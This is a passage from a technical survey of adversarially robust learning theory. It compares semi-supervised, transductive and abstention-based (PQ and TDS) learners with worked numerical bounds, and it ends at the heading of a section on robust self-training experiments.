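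| Choice | Left input labeled 1 | Left input labeled 0 | Average over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier that labels the shared point 1 | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| Any classifier that labels the shared point 0 | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| Best classifier in the class | 30% | 70% | 41.4% |

On a pair with no labeled example of its left input, every learner therefore has an average error of at least 50 percent, while the best classifier in the class has 41.4 percent. When there are many more pairs than labels, no learner can guarantee an error below about 1.2 times that of the best classifier.

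This example also supports part of the claim about known distributions. The input frequencies carry no information about the left labels, so even a learner that knows the frequencies needs labeled examples from a substantial share of the pairs. The number of labels must therefore grow with RS_U, even though VC_U is 0. If the pairs make up only a small part of the data, the same reasoning gives a requirement on the order of RS_U/ε, not the stated RS_U/ε².

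Attias and colleagues leave open what the best possible factor is when the number of labels is on the order of VC_U. No later paper appears to have narrowed the range between 3/2 and 3. For improper learners, the argument above leaves a wider range, from about 1.2 to 3.

### Choosing between the two guarantees

Before the bagging results, it could be reasonable to accept tripling η to avoid the exponential factor in the supervised bound. Now the choice is between an error of η + ε with on the order of VC/ε² labels and no unlabeled data, and an error of 3η + ε with on the order of VC_U/ε² labels plus unlabeled data, ignoring logarithmic factors.

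If η is below ε/2, GRASS can match the full agnostic guarantee of η + ε by running with the smaller tolerance ε − 2η, since 3η + (ε − 2η) = η + ε. With ε = 1 percent and η = 0.25 percent, the tolerance is 0.5 percent, which quadruples the number of labels in the bound. With η = 2 percent and the same ε, the agnostic guarantee is 3 percent, but the guarantee for GRASS stays above 6 percent however many labels it uses.

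Comparing the bounds at a fixed number of labels n is more useful. Let b = (VC + log(1/δ))/n, which is bagging's error bound in the realizable case, apart from the constant C. To favor GRASS, suppose VC_U is so small and unlabeled data so plentiful that GRASS's guarantee is 3η. With C = 1, the first-order bound for bagging is η + √(ηb) + b. The table uses b = 1 percent, which takes about a million labels when VC = 10,000.

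| Lowest robust error η | Guarantee for GRASS | Guarantee for bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 0 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 2% | 6% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 15% | 8.2% |

The two guarantees are equal exactly when η = b, the error that bagging would have in the realizable case with the same labels, and GRASS is preferable when η is smaller. A larger C raises the crossing point, but it remains proportional to VC/n. With ten times as many labels, GRASS is preferable only for η up to about 0.1 percent. Once η reaches 1/6, the GRASS guarantee is no better than the 50 percent error that a constant classifier can achieve.

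A learner can choose between the two methods without knowing η by running both and keeping the classifier that makes fewer robust errors on held-out labeled examples. This takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² additional labels. It also avoids rejecting a method only because its guarantee is too pessimistic.

### A slightly weaker comparison

Later work has simplified semi-supervised robust learning by changing what the learner is compared with. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, measure the learner's error under attacks of size r but compare it with the best classifier's error under slightly larger attacks, of size (1 + γ)r. In the threshold example, γ = 0.2 raises the comparison attack size from 0.05 to 0.06 and the lowest robust error from 0.1 to 0.12.

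Their supervised method for the realizable case runs RERM against the larger attack and then smooths the result, giving each input the label that the classifier assigns to most of a small region around it. The number of labels grows linearly with the VC dimension, the number of coordinates and log(1/γ). The same ideas give a semi-supervised learner that has bounds comparable to those of GRASS and doesn't use the one-inclusion graph. Smoothing can produce a classifier outside the class, and Ashtiani and colleagues prove that learners restricted to the class (proper learners) can fail even with this tolerance. For the agnostic case, they still cite the GRASS result, with its factor of 3.

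### More than two classes and real-valued labels

Most of these theorems assume two classes, but some of the arguments don't need to. The bound η + 2e + ε/3 holds for any number of classes, because it depends only on where a classifier is right or wrong. The obstacle to extending GRASS beyond two classes is its first stage, which relies on a theorem about partial classifiers with two labels.

The 2019 supervised guarantees extend to several classes if the graph dimension replaces the VC dimension. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set of points that has a reference labeling such that, for every subset, some classifier agrees with the labeling on that subset and disagrees with it on all the other points in the set. With two classes, it equals the VC dimension.

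Hanneke and Shaeiri state their results for two labels, but their counting proof for the realizable case extends to more than two in the same way. If the most common label in a vote is wrong, at least half of the voters are wrong. The rest of the proof depends only on patterns of errors, and the graph dimension limits how many of these are possible. Bagging therefore makes at most 60d leave-one-out errors, where d is the graph dimension. The second stage of GRASS would still need an agnostic version of this result.

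For real-valued labels, Ashtiani and colleagues cite 2023 work by Idan Attias and Steve Hanneke that derived upper bounds similar to the earlier ones for classification. Robust regression of this kind needs measures of richness other than the VC dimension, because a prediction can be nearly right and the VC dimension only counts exact labels.

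## Labeling a perturbed test set that is seen in advance

A semi-supervised learner has to choose its classifier before the attacker acts, so the classifier must work on every input that might occur. A transductive learner only has to label one batch of test inputs, and it can look at the perturbed inputs first. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues proved that a simple learner can exploit this. Their guarantee avoided the factor VC* that guarantees for inductive learners still had at the time, but it compared the learner's error with the best classifier's error against a stronger attacker than the real one.

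### The order of moves

As in the transductive setting introduced earlier, the attacker knows all the data and the learner's algorithm, and it replaces each test input x with some z in U(x) before the learner acts. There are n training and n test examples. In the main theorems, the attacker may also perturb the training inputs, but not their labels.

The learner never sees the original inputs, but it knows what the attacker is allowed to do. So for any perturbed input z, it can work out which inputs the attacker could have turned into z. Montasser and colleagues write this set of possible originals as U⁻¹(z). If the attacker can move an input by a distance of up to r, U⁻¹(z) is the ball of radius r around z.

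### The learning rule

In the realizable case, the learner may choose any classifier in the class that passes two checks:

- For every training point z with label y, the classifier gives the label y to all possible originals of z.
- For every test point z, the classifier gives z and all its possible originals the same label. Either label will do.

The check on the test points needs no labels, which is why the learner can carry it out.

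The class of flawed classifiers on which every proper inductive learner fails shows what the learner gains by acting after the adversary. Ashtiani and colleagues' 2025 paper on tolerance gives a version of this class on a line. With the earlier numbers, each classifier is flawed at 100 of 300 inputs, and the data come evenly from 200 of the 300. In this version, a flaw at an input is a sequence of wrongly labeled points that come arbitrarily close to the input but don't include it.

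A proper inductive learner fails because it commits to a classifier first, and the attacker can then use any flaw in that classifier. In the transductive setting, the attacker has to submit its points before the learner chooses a classifier. Any classifier that passes the checks gives each submitted z the same label as its original x, and every classifier in the class labels x correctly, so the learner makes no errors on the batch. At least one classifier always passes, namely the one whose flaws are all at the 100 inputs that don't occur. The learner may choose a different classifier that has flaws at inputs outside the batch, but the attacker can no longer submit those inputs.

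### Why few test labels are wrong

The realizable bound requires some classifier in the class to have zero robust error against the stronger attacker, so that at least one classifier passes both checks. The proof then has three steps.

In the first, errors on perturbed points become errors on the originals. The true original x of a test point z is one of z's possible originals, so the chosen classifier gives z and x the same label and is wrong on z exactly when it is wrong on x. By the same reasoning, it is right on every original training input. This holds even if the learner doesn't know where the originals are.

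The second step is to bound the number of ways that classifiers in the class can label the 2n original inputs. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d allows at most about (2n)^d labelings. The attacker's choices influence which classifier the learner picks, but this bound stays the same however many perturbations are available to the attacker.

The last step uses the random split of the 2n originals into training and test sets. The learner can choose a fixed labeling with s errors only if all s errors fall in the test half, since any error in the training half would rule the labeling out. The chance of this is at most 2^(−s). The first error lands in the test half with probability 1/2, and each further error has a slightly smaller chance because the earlier ones have already taken places there.

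Suppose d = 10 and n = 10,000. There are at most 20,000^10 labelings, or about 10^43. For a labeling with at least 148 errors, the chance that all of them fall in the test half is at most 2^(−148), or about 3 · 10^(−45). Multiplying the two gives 3 percent. With at least 95 percent confidence, then, the learner makes no more than 147 errors on the 10,000 test inputs, which is about 1.5 percent. The general bound on the share of errors is

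(d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

The proof covers every classifier that passes the checks, so the learner can break ties however it likes.

The logarithm comes from counting labelings, not from the attack. It also appears in ordinary transductive learning, where *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (Yang, 2026) proves a bound on the order of d log(en/d)/n for standard empirical risk minimization when the test batch is at least as large as the training set. This bound is a logarithmic factor above the lower bound of Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz, but Yang notes that a randomized learner can remove the factor.

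### When no classifier passes every check

Let η₂ be the lowest robust error in the class against the stronger attacker. If η₂ is above zero, the class may contain no classifier that passes both checks everywhere. In that case, the learner chooses a classifier that minimizes the larger of two failure rates, one for the check on the training points and one for the check on the test points.

Montasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the test batch is at most

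2η₂ + C · √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

for some constant C. To see where the factor of 2 comes from, let η₂ be 2 percent and ignore sampling error.

- The best classifier against the stronger attacker fails each check at no more than 2 percent of the points. The chosen classifier's larger failure rate can't be higher than that.
- The chosen classifier is therefore wrong on at most 2 percent of the original training inputs. Standard theory carries this over to the original test inputs.
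- A perturbed test point gets the wrong label only if the classifier is wrong on its original or gives the two different labels. Each happens for at most 2 percent of the batch, so the total is at most 4 percent.

This is the earlier split of robust error into accuracy and stability, with η₂ counted once for each part.

### Adapting to the attacker

The VC dimension can overstate how many labelings matter, because the learner considers only classifiers that pass the checks. Montasser and colleagues therefore define the relaxed robust shattering dimension. In the form their theorems use, it is the size of the largest set of inputs with the following property. For every labeling of the inputs, the attacker could move each input to some point z so that a single classifier in the class gives the desired label to all possible originals of each z. The points z may differ between labelings. This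 dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, because every input is a possible original of its own z. It can replace d in the realizable bound.

If the attacker can turn any input into any other, every input is a possible original of every z, so only the two constant classifiers can pass the checks. The relaxed dimension is therefore at most 1, even if the class contains all classifiers and has infinite VC dimension. With n = 10,000, the bound is then about 0.2 percent.

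For linear classifiers and attacks limited by Euclidean distance, however, the relaxed dimension equals the VC dimension, so it gives no improvement. The attacker can move an input a distance r directly away from the decision boundary. The ball of radius r around the new point still includes the input and lies entirely on the input's side of the boundary. Any set of inputs that linear classifiers can shatter in the ordinary sense therefore also counts toward the relaxed dimension. For the same classifiers, VC_U, which governs the number of labels in semi-supervised learning, can be a hundred times smaller than the VC dimension.

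The paper also states an agnostic bound with the relaxed dimension under the square root and 3η₂ in place of 2η₂. The printed proof doesn't establish this bound, because its last step replaces √(2 ln 2 · H(η₂)) with η₂, where H is the binary entropy function. That step requires the square root to be at most η₂, but at η₂ = 2 percent it is about 44 percent. The bound may still be true, but the 2η₂ bound with the VC dimension is safer to use.

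### The price of the larger attacker

The stronger attacker in these theorems can replace x with any input whose perturbation set overlaps U(x). If the real attacker can move inputs by up to r, the stronger one can move them by up to 2r. The radius doubles because the learner checks a ball of radius r around z, and z may be at distance r from x. A classifier is sure to pass this check only if it is correct everywhere within 2r of x.

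In the threshold example from the first section, the lowest robust error η is 10 percent. Doubling the radius raises it to 20 percent (η₂), so the transductive learner's error is only guaranteed to be at most 40 percent plus the sampling term.

The guarantee can be vacuous even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, 0 with label 0 and 3 with label 1, and r is 1. A threshold at 1.5 is perfectly robust at this radius. At radius 2, the perturbation sets are the intervals from −2 to 2 and from 1 to 5, which overlap. Every classifier therefore fails on at least one point, so η₂ is one half and the bound of 2η₂ is 100 percent.

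The learner itself does badly here, so a better proof wouldn't help. Suppose the attacker moves every test input at 0 to 1 and every test input at 3 to 2. The possible originals of 1 run from 0 to 2, and those of 2 run from 1 to 3. The threshold at 1.5 lies inside both intervals, so it fails the stability check on the entire batch. A threshold below 0 passes that check everywhere and is wrong on only half of the training points, so the learner picks it over 1.5. Every threshold the learner could choose mislabels about half of the batch, whereas RERM needs just one labeled example from each class to find a threshold with zero robust error.

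Montasser and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which the lowest robust error for a class of VC dimension 1 is 0 against the real attacker and 1 against the stronger one, on the same distribution. Their learner also fails in this case. They leave open whether another transductive learner could compete with the best classifier against the real attacker.

### Why the usual conversion fails

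An inductive learner can still be used as a transductive one when there is an attacker. Its classifier doesn't depend on the test batch, so the attacker's best strategy is to pick the worst perturbation of each input separately. The expected error rate on the batch then equals the classifier's expected robust error.

The conversion in the other direction relied on hiding the new input among training examples with their labels removed. Under attack, the new input arrives perturbed, while the other inputs in the batch are clean. The learner can't perturb the clean inputs as the attacker would, because the right perturbations depend on labels and on a strategy it doesn't know.

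An attacker that needs only a single error, on a known test point, can try leaving the other points clean. The transductive guarantee still applies to such a batch, but it limits only the number of errors, so it may still allow the one the attacker needs.

An example shows how badly this can fail. There are a billion equally likely inputs, all with the true label 0, and the attacker can put a mark on any of them. The class consists of a classifier that labels everything 0 and, for each input, a classifier that labels only that input 1, whether or not it is marked. Its VC dimension is 1. All these classifiers pass the stability checks, so the learner may return any of them that fits the training data. Suppose that if exactly one test input has a mark and this input did not occur in training, the learner chooses the classifier that labels it 1, and otherwise chooses the one that labels everything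 0.

On a batch of 1,000 test inputs, which almost certainly contains no repeats, this learner makes at most one error whatever the attacker does. Used as an inductive learner, it mislabels nearly every input under attack. The attacker marks the new input and no other input in the batch has a mark, so the tie-breaking rule makes the new input the one error. Without an attacker, nothing would distinguish the new input from the others, so its chance of being the one error would be 1 in 1,000. A more sensible tie-breaking rule would avoid the problem in this class, but the transductive guarantee doesn't require one.

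The conversion would work for a transductive learner whose guarantee holds for a batch of one, since the learner could simply run afresh on every new input. The one-inclusion graph has this property in ordinary learning. The guarantee here does not, and it depends heavily on the size of the batch. The published theorem assumes as many test inputs as training inputs, but the same three steps work for a batch of m test inputs. The bound on the share of errors becomes

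(d ln(n + m) + ln(1/δ)) / (m ln(1 + n/m)).

The table gives the result for d = 10, n = 10,000 and 95 percent confidence.

| Test inputs in the batch | Errors at most | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No guarantee | None |
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 147 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,249 | 1.2% |

The total number of errors stays small, but even a few errors are a large share of a small batch. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a system that has to answer one request at a time.

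In 2021, the failed conversion left open the possibility that robust learning is fundamentally easier in the transductive setting. The 2026 bagging results largely ruled this out for worst-case rates, because they give a rate of order d/n in the realizable case and no transductive learner can improve on that order.

### Comparison with bagging

Any inductive learner can label a batch, so the voting methods of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri are also transductive learners. They compete with the classifier that does best against the real attacker, which answers the question left open in 2021. In the example with points at 0 and 3, they find a perfectly robust classifier once every resampled training set contains both points.

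The table compares the 2021 rule with bagging on a batch as large as the training set. It leaves out constants and terms that depend on δ, except in the row with numbers.

| | Transductive rule, 2021 | Bagging, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the best classifier at | Radius 2r | Radius r |
| Error in the realizable case | VC · log n/n | VC/n |
| Proved bound for VC = 10 and n = 10,000 | 1.5%, with 95% confidence | 3.5% on average |
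| Error in the agnostic case | 2η₂ + √(VC/n) | η + √(η · VC/n) + VC/n |
| Output | A member of the class | A vote |
| Computation in the realizable case | One search over training and test data | On the order of VC* calls to RERM |
| Perturbed training inputs | Allowed | Not covered |

Bagging has the better rate, but the older rule has the smaller bound in the table's numerical row. The general constant in the proof by Hanneke and Shaeiri is 60, which would make the bagging bound 6 percent. Solving the inequality in their counting proof directly for d = 10 lowers the maximum number of leave-one-out errors from 600 to 348, which gives the 3.5 percent in the table. The transductive bound has a logarithm where the bagging bound has a constant of about 35, and log₂(2n) doesn't reach 35 until n exceeds ten billion. So if some classifier is perfectly robust at radius 2r and the batch is large,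 the 2021 theorem gives the tighter guarantee at any realistic sample size. However, these constants reflect how the proofs work and are weak evidence of which method would make fewer errors in practice.

At this sample size, the comparison already favors bagging for batches of about 1,000 or fewer, because bagging's average error doesn't depend on batch size. In the agnostic case, the first-order term and the smaller radius also favor bagging, unless η₂ is close to zero.

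The advantage of a proper output is smaller than it looks. Montasser and colleagues point out that any transductive learner can be made proper by replacing its labels for the batch with the closest labeling that some member of the class produces. In the realizable case, some member of the class labels the whole batch correctly. If bagging mislabels a share ε of the batch, the closest labeling therefore differs from bagging's on at most a share ε, so its error is at most 2ε. In the agnostic case, an error of η + ε becomes at most 3η + 2ε. The resulting classifier belongs to the class, but the guarantee covers its labels only on this batch.

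The transductive learner can be proper because it chooses its classifier after the attacker has perturbed the test inputs, not because the radius is doubled. In Ashtiani and colleagues' version of the flawed class, the flaws come arbitrarily close to the inputs, so a classifier has the same robust error at radius r as at 2r. Proper inductive learners fail on this class even when the comparison uses radius 2r.

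The rule also replaces many calls to RERM with a single search, but this search may be harder than one of those calls. For a linear classifier, the label of a training point determines which side of the boundary its ball must be on. The ball around a test point may be on either side as long as the boundary doesn't cut through it, so the learner has to choose sides for all the test points at once. For neural networks, Montasser and colleagues suggest approximating the search by adversarial training that fits the labeled training data robustly and makes predictions stable around the perturbed test inputs. Their theorem does not cover a network that only approximately passes the checks and whose VC dimension is far larger than the number of examples. Experiments also need to test whether defenses that adapt to test inputs in this way withstand attacks designed for them.

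The clearest remaining advantage of the transductive theorem concerns perturbed training inputs. The bagging theorems assume that the training inputs are unperturbed independent draws. If the attacker fixes in advance how it will alter each possible training input, without looking at the sample, the altered examples are still independent draws from one distribution. The learner can then run bagging on them against attacks of size 2r, because the ball of radius 2r around an altered input contains the ball of radius r around its original. This gives an error on the order of d/n at radius r if some classifier is perfectly robust at radius 3r. But the argument fails when the attacker sees the whole training set before altering it, since the altered examples may then depend on one another. The transductive theorem allows that attacker and only needs a perfectly robust classifier at radius 2r.

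### The question about the number of coordinates

The doubled radius makes the 2021 result a form of learning with tolerance, as Ashtiani and colleagues describe it. It corresponds to γ = 1 in their comparison radius of (1 + γ)r. Their own inductive bound on the number of labels depends on the number of coordinates D because their analysis covers each perturbation set with small balls. Even at γ = 1, the number of balls needed is exponential in D, and its logarithm enters the sample bound as a factor of order D. For color images of 32 by 32 pixels, D is 3,072.

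The transductive bound has no such factor, so in 2025 they asked whether an inductive learner could also avoid it at γ = 1. Montasser showed in 2026 that it can in the realizable case, where the bagging bound doesn't depend on the number of coordinates or require any tolerance. Ashtiani and colleagues had hoped to avoid the factor with their own simpler smoothing method, but the bagging proof doesn't show whether that method can.

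Tolerance protects neither kind of learner from an attacker who exceeds the assumed limits. If the attacker moves a test input by more than r, the original may lie outside the ball that the transductive learner checks. The perturbed point and its original can then get different labels, and the first step of the proof fails. Bagging has the same weakness, because RERM trains only against perturbations of the assumed size.

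## Arbitrary test inputs and the option to abstain

All the guarantees so far assume that the attacker stays within known perturbation sets, but real attackers often don't. Spammers, for example, get banned pictures past filters by covering part of them with a large colored rectangle, which completely changes many pixels. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the attacker submit any test inputs. Their learner sees the test inputs before answering and may abstain, or decline to label, on some of them. The main results assume that one classifier f in the class labels every training and test input correctly.

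### Why the learner needs to abstain and to see the test inputs

Suppose every training input is the number 0, with label 0, and the hypothesis class is the set of thresholds on a line. The attacker submits a test batch in which every input is 1. A threshold at 0.5 labels these inputs 1 and a threshold at 2 labels them 0, and both fit the training data. If a coin flip decides which threshold is correct, a learner that can't abstain is wrong on half of the batch on average. Neither more training examples of this kind nor seeing the batch helps.

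The option to abstain is not enough if the learner decides where to abstain before it sees the test inputs. If it answers even one input wrongly instead of abstaining, an attacker can submit that input a thousand times, and every answer will be wrong. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues found that SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, failed on near-copies of a few misclassified letters. A rule that abstains on every possible error would stop this attack, but Jyrki Kivinen showed in 1990 that learning such a rule can take exponentially many examples, even for rectangles.

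A learner that sees the batch can detect the repetition. Suppose each classifier in the class labels one interval 1 and everything else 0, and all 10,000 training inputs are labeled 0. The correct interval must then lie in a gap between neighboring training inputs. The learner abstains in every gap that contains more than 100 of the 10,000 test inputs and answers 0 everywhere else. It makes at most 100 errors, or 1 percent of the batch, because the correct interval lies in only one gap.

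This rule also rarely makes the learner abstain on ordinary inputs, meaning new draws from the training distribution. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs each, and the probability that an ordinary input falls in a given gap averages about 1 in 10,000. The learner therefore abstains on about 1 percent of ordinary inputs, or about 6 percent if the attacker fills the widest gaps.

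### What the guarantee limits

Goldwasser and colleagues limit both the share of test inputs that the learner answers wrongly and the share of ordinary inputs on which it abstains. They call the problem PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q.

No guarantee can limit abstentions on arbitrary test inputs, because in the example with training inputs at 0 and test inputs at 1, the learner should abstain on every test input. But if P and Q are similar, abstentions on Q are limited, because the abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If it is 10 percent and the learner abstains on 2 percent of inputs from P, it abstains on at most 12 percent of inputs from Q.

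A transductive version of the guarantee allows a stronger attacker. The learner first trains a classifier h on n labeled examples. The attacker, who knows h and the training data, can replace any number of n ordinary test inputs with arbitrary inputs. The learner then sees the resulting batch and decides where to abstain. The guarantee limits the number of wrong answers on this batch. It also limits the number of original test inputs that fall where the learner abstains, and therefore the number of abstentions on inputs the attacker left unchanged.

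### An algorithm that searches for disagreement

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, called Rejectron, starts with a classifier h in the class that fits the training data. It then repeats two steps:

1. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet set aside.
2. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever it disagrees with h and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop and label the remaining inputs with h.

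The correct classifier f is always a candidate in step 1, because both f and h fit the training data. When the algorithm stops, h therefore disagrees with f, and so is wrong, on at most a fraction ε of the batch, not counting the inputs on which the learner abstains. This bound holds for every possible batch and requires no assumption about probability.

The limit on abstentions relies on the counting argument from the previous section. Each round sets aside more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. If 1/ε is a whole number, at most 1/ε classifiers, including h, determine where the learner answers. These classifiers can label the 2n original inputs in at most about (2n)^(d/ε) ways, where d is the VC dimension. The learner never abstains on a training input, and a random split is unlikely to put many abstentions in the test half and none in the training half. With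 probability at least 1 − δ, the share of original test inputs on which the learner abstains is at most

((d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

The table gives this limit for d = 10 and 95 percent confidence.

| Wrong answers, at most | Abstentions on original inputs, n = 10,000 | Abstentions on original inputs, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No guarantee | 2.1% |
| 2% | 71% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.4% |
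| 12.5% | 11.5% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 0.1% |

With 10,000 examples, the best balance is about 12 percent for each. The published theorem gives 17 percent because of looser rounding. For the same d and n, the transductive rule for bounded perturbations gives at most 1.5 percent wrong answers without abstaining, if some classifier is perfectly robust at twice the attack radius.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a guarantee for future inputs from Q, but its constants are larger. With 10,000 labeled examples and 10,000 test inputs, it allows up to 57 percent wrong answers and 29 percent abstentions, so it is useless at that size. With a million of each, the limits are 6.8 and 3.4 percent.

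### Why the rate is slower than in ordinary learning

Balancing errors and abstentions requires ε to be on the order of √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, whereas ordinary learning in the realizable case achieves d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on √(d/n) in general. A simple construction, which may differ from theirs, shows where the square root comes from.

Let n = 10,000 and d = 4. Under P, there are 200 rare inputs, each with probability 1/10,000, and one common input with the remaining probability of 0.98, which always has the label 0. Each classifier in the class assigns the label 1 to exactly four of the rare inputs. The test distribution Q is uniform over the 200 rare inputs.

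The training sample misses about 37 percent of the rare inputs, or 74 of them. If the learner abstains on all of these, it abstains on 74/10,000 of ordinary inputs, or 0.74 percent. If it labels them all 0, it mislabels on average about 1.5 of the four inputs with label 1, and the mislabeled inputs make up 0.74 percent of Q. If it abstains on some and labels the others 0, its abstention rate on ordinary inputs and its error rate on Q still add up to 0.74 percent on average. The same mistakes would have a probability of only about 0.015 percent under P, because the rare inputs are 50 times as frequent under Q.

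Unlabeled test data would not help in this example, because the learner may already know Q exactly. In the worst case, the learner therefore needs on the order of d/ε² labeled examples to keep errors and abstentions below ε. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in the transductive setting the learner also needs on the order of d/ε² test inputs.

The requirement is even harder to meet when no classifier is perfect. If the best classifier has an error rate of up to η on both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that its error and abstention rates both stay below √(η/8). This bound is 5 percent for η = 2 percent. For η = 0.02 percent, it is 0.5 percent, which is 25 times η.

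### Abstaining on every manipulated input

The guarantee allows the learner to abstain on every input that the attacker has changed. In the previous section's example, the training inputs are at 0 and 3, and the attacker moves the test inputs to 1 and 2. Thresholds at 0.5 and 2.5 both fit the training data but disagree at 1 and 2, so Rejectron abstains on the whole batch. It makes no errors and would answer any unchanged input, so it meets the guarantee without labeling a single test input.

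If a learner knows that the attacker can move inputs by at most 1, it can use RERM to label the whole batch correctly. Knowing the perturbation set lets it label inputs on which Rejectron has to abstain. Robust error counts every failure to give the correct label, including abstentions, so a low error rate in PQ learning does not imply low robust error.

Whether abstaining is good enough depends on the application. A filter can send doubtful pictures to a human reviewer, but an attacker who changes half of the inputs can create a lot of work for that reviewer. A self-driving car can't always wait for a reviewer. The method also requires a batch of test inputs, although Montasser notes that later work extends it to inputs that arrive one at a time.

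With limited computation, even detecting an attack may be impossible. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) consider defenses that either answer an attacker's batch mostly correctly or flag it at a different rate from ordinary inputs. They prove that every classification task learnable within their computational limits has such a defense or has an attack that fools every defender whose computing resources are below roughly the square root of the attacker's. This attack is not noticeably easier to flag than ordinary inputs.

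### Making the search efficient

Rejectron can carry out step 1 with a routine that minimizes standard error. It copies each training input n + 1 times with the label from h, and adds each remaining test input once with the label opposite to h's. The classifier with the fewest errors on this artificial data set is the one step 1 requires. But usually no classifier fits all the artificial labels, so the routine has to minimize error on noisy labels even though the real labels have no noise. For many simple classes, this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

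*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that a weaker routine, a reliable learner, is enough. A reliable learner must make almost no false positives and nearly as few false negatives as the best classifier that makes no false positives. The paper's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, divides the inputs by the label that h gives them. Within each part, it trains reliable learners to pick out test inputs but not training inputs, and it abstains on the test inputs they pick out.

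The division is necessary. Suppose the classifiers are lines through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v. Every line that avoids the four points puts u and −u on opposite sides, and does the same with v and −v, so no line separates the training inputs from the new ones. After the division, each part contains only one point from each pair, and a line can separate the training point from the new one.

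Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that an efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner. PQ learning therefore appears to be harder than ordinary realizable learning and easier than agnostic learning. There is an efficient PQ learner for parities, which test whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of 1s, but no efficient method is known for learning parities from noisy labels. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions, which require certain bits to have certain values, would solve the long-standing open problem of learning DNF formulas (several conjunctions joined by "or").

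These results allow any training distribution. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), by Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan, still allows any test distribution but assumes a well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution over bit strings. The learner either rejects the whole test set, rather than individual inputs, or returns a classifier with low error on it. It must return a classifier when the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. Under these assumptions, this approach, called TDS learning, is efficient for linear classifiers, intersections of several of them, and decision trees.

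*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), by Surbhi Goel and colleagues, gave the first efficient algorithms that abstain on individual inputs, again for known training distributions. The algorithms require that the correct classifier lie everywhere between two low-degree polynomials whose squared difference is small on average over the training distribution. The learner can easily measure averages of low-degree polynomials on unlabeled test inputs, so it can detect test inputs that concentrate where the two polynomials are far apart.

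For DNF formulas, the known polynomials of this kind have a very high degree. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) requires only the average difference to be small, not the average squared difference. The algorithm first learns a classifier from the training data. It then takes the inputs that this classifier labels 1 and searches for a polynomial whose average is much larger over the test data than over the training data. It abstains on those inputs where the polynomial is largest. It does the same for inputs labeled 0 and repeats until it finds no such polynomial.

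For a DNF formula of size s on D uniformly random bits, with fixed error and abstention rates, this reduces the running time from about D^√s to D^(O(log² s)). For classifiers that test the sign of a quadratic polynomial on such bits, it reduces the time from exponential in D to polynomial. The DNF improvement is asymptotic, so the constants and logarithms in the exponents matter for small formulas.

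*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the training distribution can be anything, rejecting whole test sets is as hard as judging each input, up to polynomial factors in running time. Suppose a TDS learner, which accepts or rejects a test set as a whole, rejects a set of m test inputs. If we start with m training inputs and replace them with test inputs one at a time, the chance of rejection must change noticeably at some step. We can use that step to distinguish a single test input from a training input slightly better than guessing.

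Boosting combines many such weak tests to divide the input space into regions. In regions where the TDS learner accepts, its classifier is safe to use. The new learner abstains in regions where almost all inputs come from the test set. It can give any answer where almost all come from the training set, because few test inputs fall there.

Efficient TDS learning of linear classifiers for every training distribution would therefore also solve the open problem about DNF formulas, even if a wide margin separates the classes. Assumptions about the training distribution avoid this obstacle, and giving the learner more information can too. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for linear classifiers that works for arbitrary distributions. This learner may query the labels of inputs it chooses before it receives the test set.

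The remaining difficulty arises when even the best classifier in the class makes errors. If its error is η and there is no shift, the usual agnostic version of TDS learning allows an accepted classifier to have error 3η + ε, although ordinary agnostic learning achieves η + ε. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, replaces this guarantee with the requirement that, for every classifier g in the class, the learner's classifier h disagrees with g on a fraction of test inputs no larger than g's training error plus ε. Checking this requires no test labels.

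If g errs on 2 percent of the training data and 2 percent of the test data, h can disagree with it on at most 2 percent + ε of the test inputs, so h's test error is at most 4 percent + ε instead of 6 percent + ε. Without shift, an existing reduction turns efficient methods that meet the condition into efficient agnostic learners with error η + ε, so known hardness results for agnostic learning also apply to the new version. For linear classifiers with D Gaussian coordinates, existing algorithms take about D^(1/ε²) time, up to logarithms in the exponent. Stavropoulos proves that algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages need at least D^(Ω(1/ε)) time, so their running time grows quickly as ε shrinks, even under this convenient training distribution.

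## Experiments with robust self-training on images

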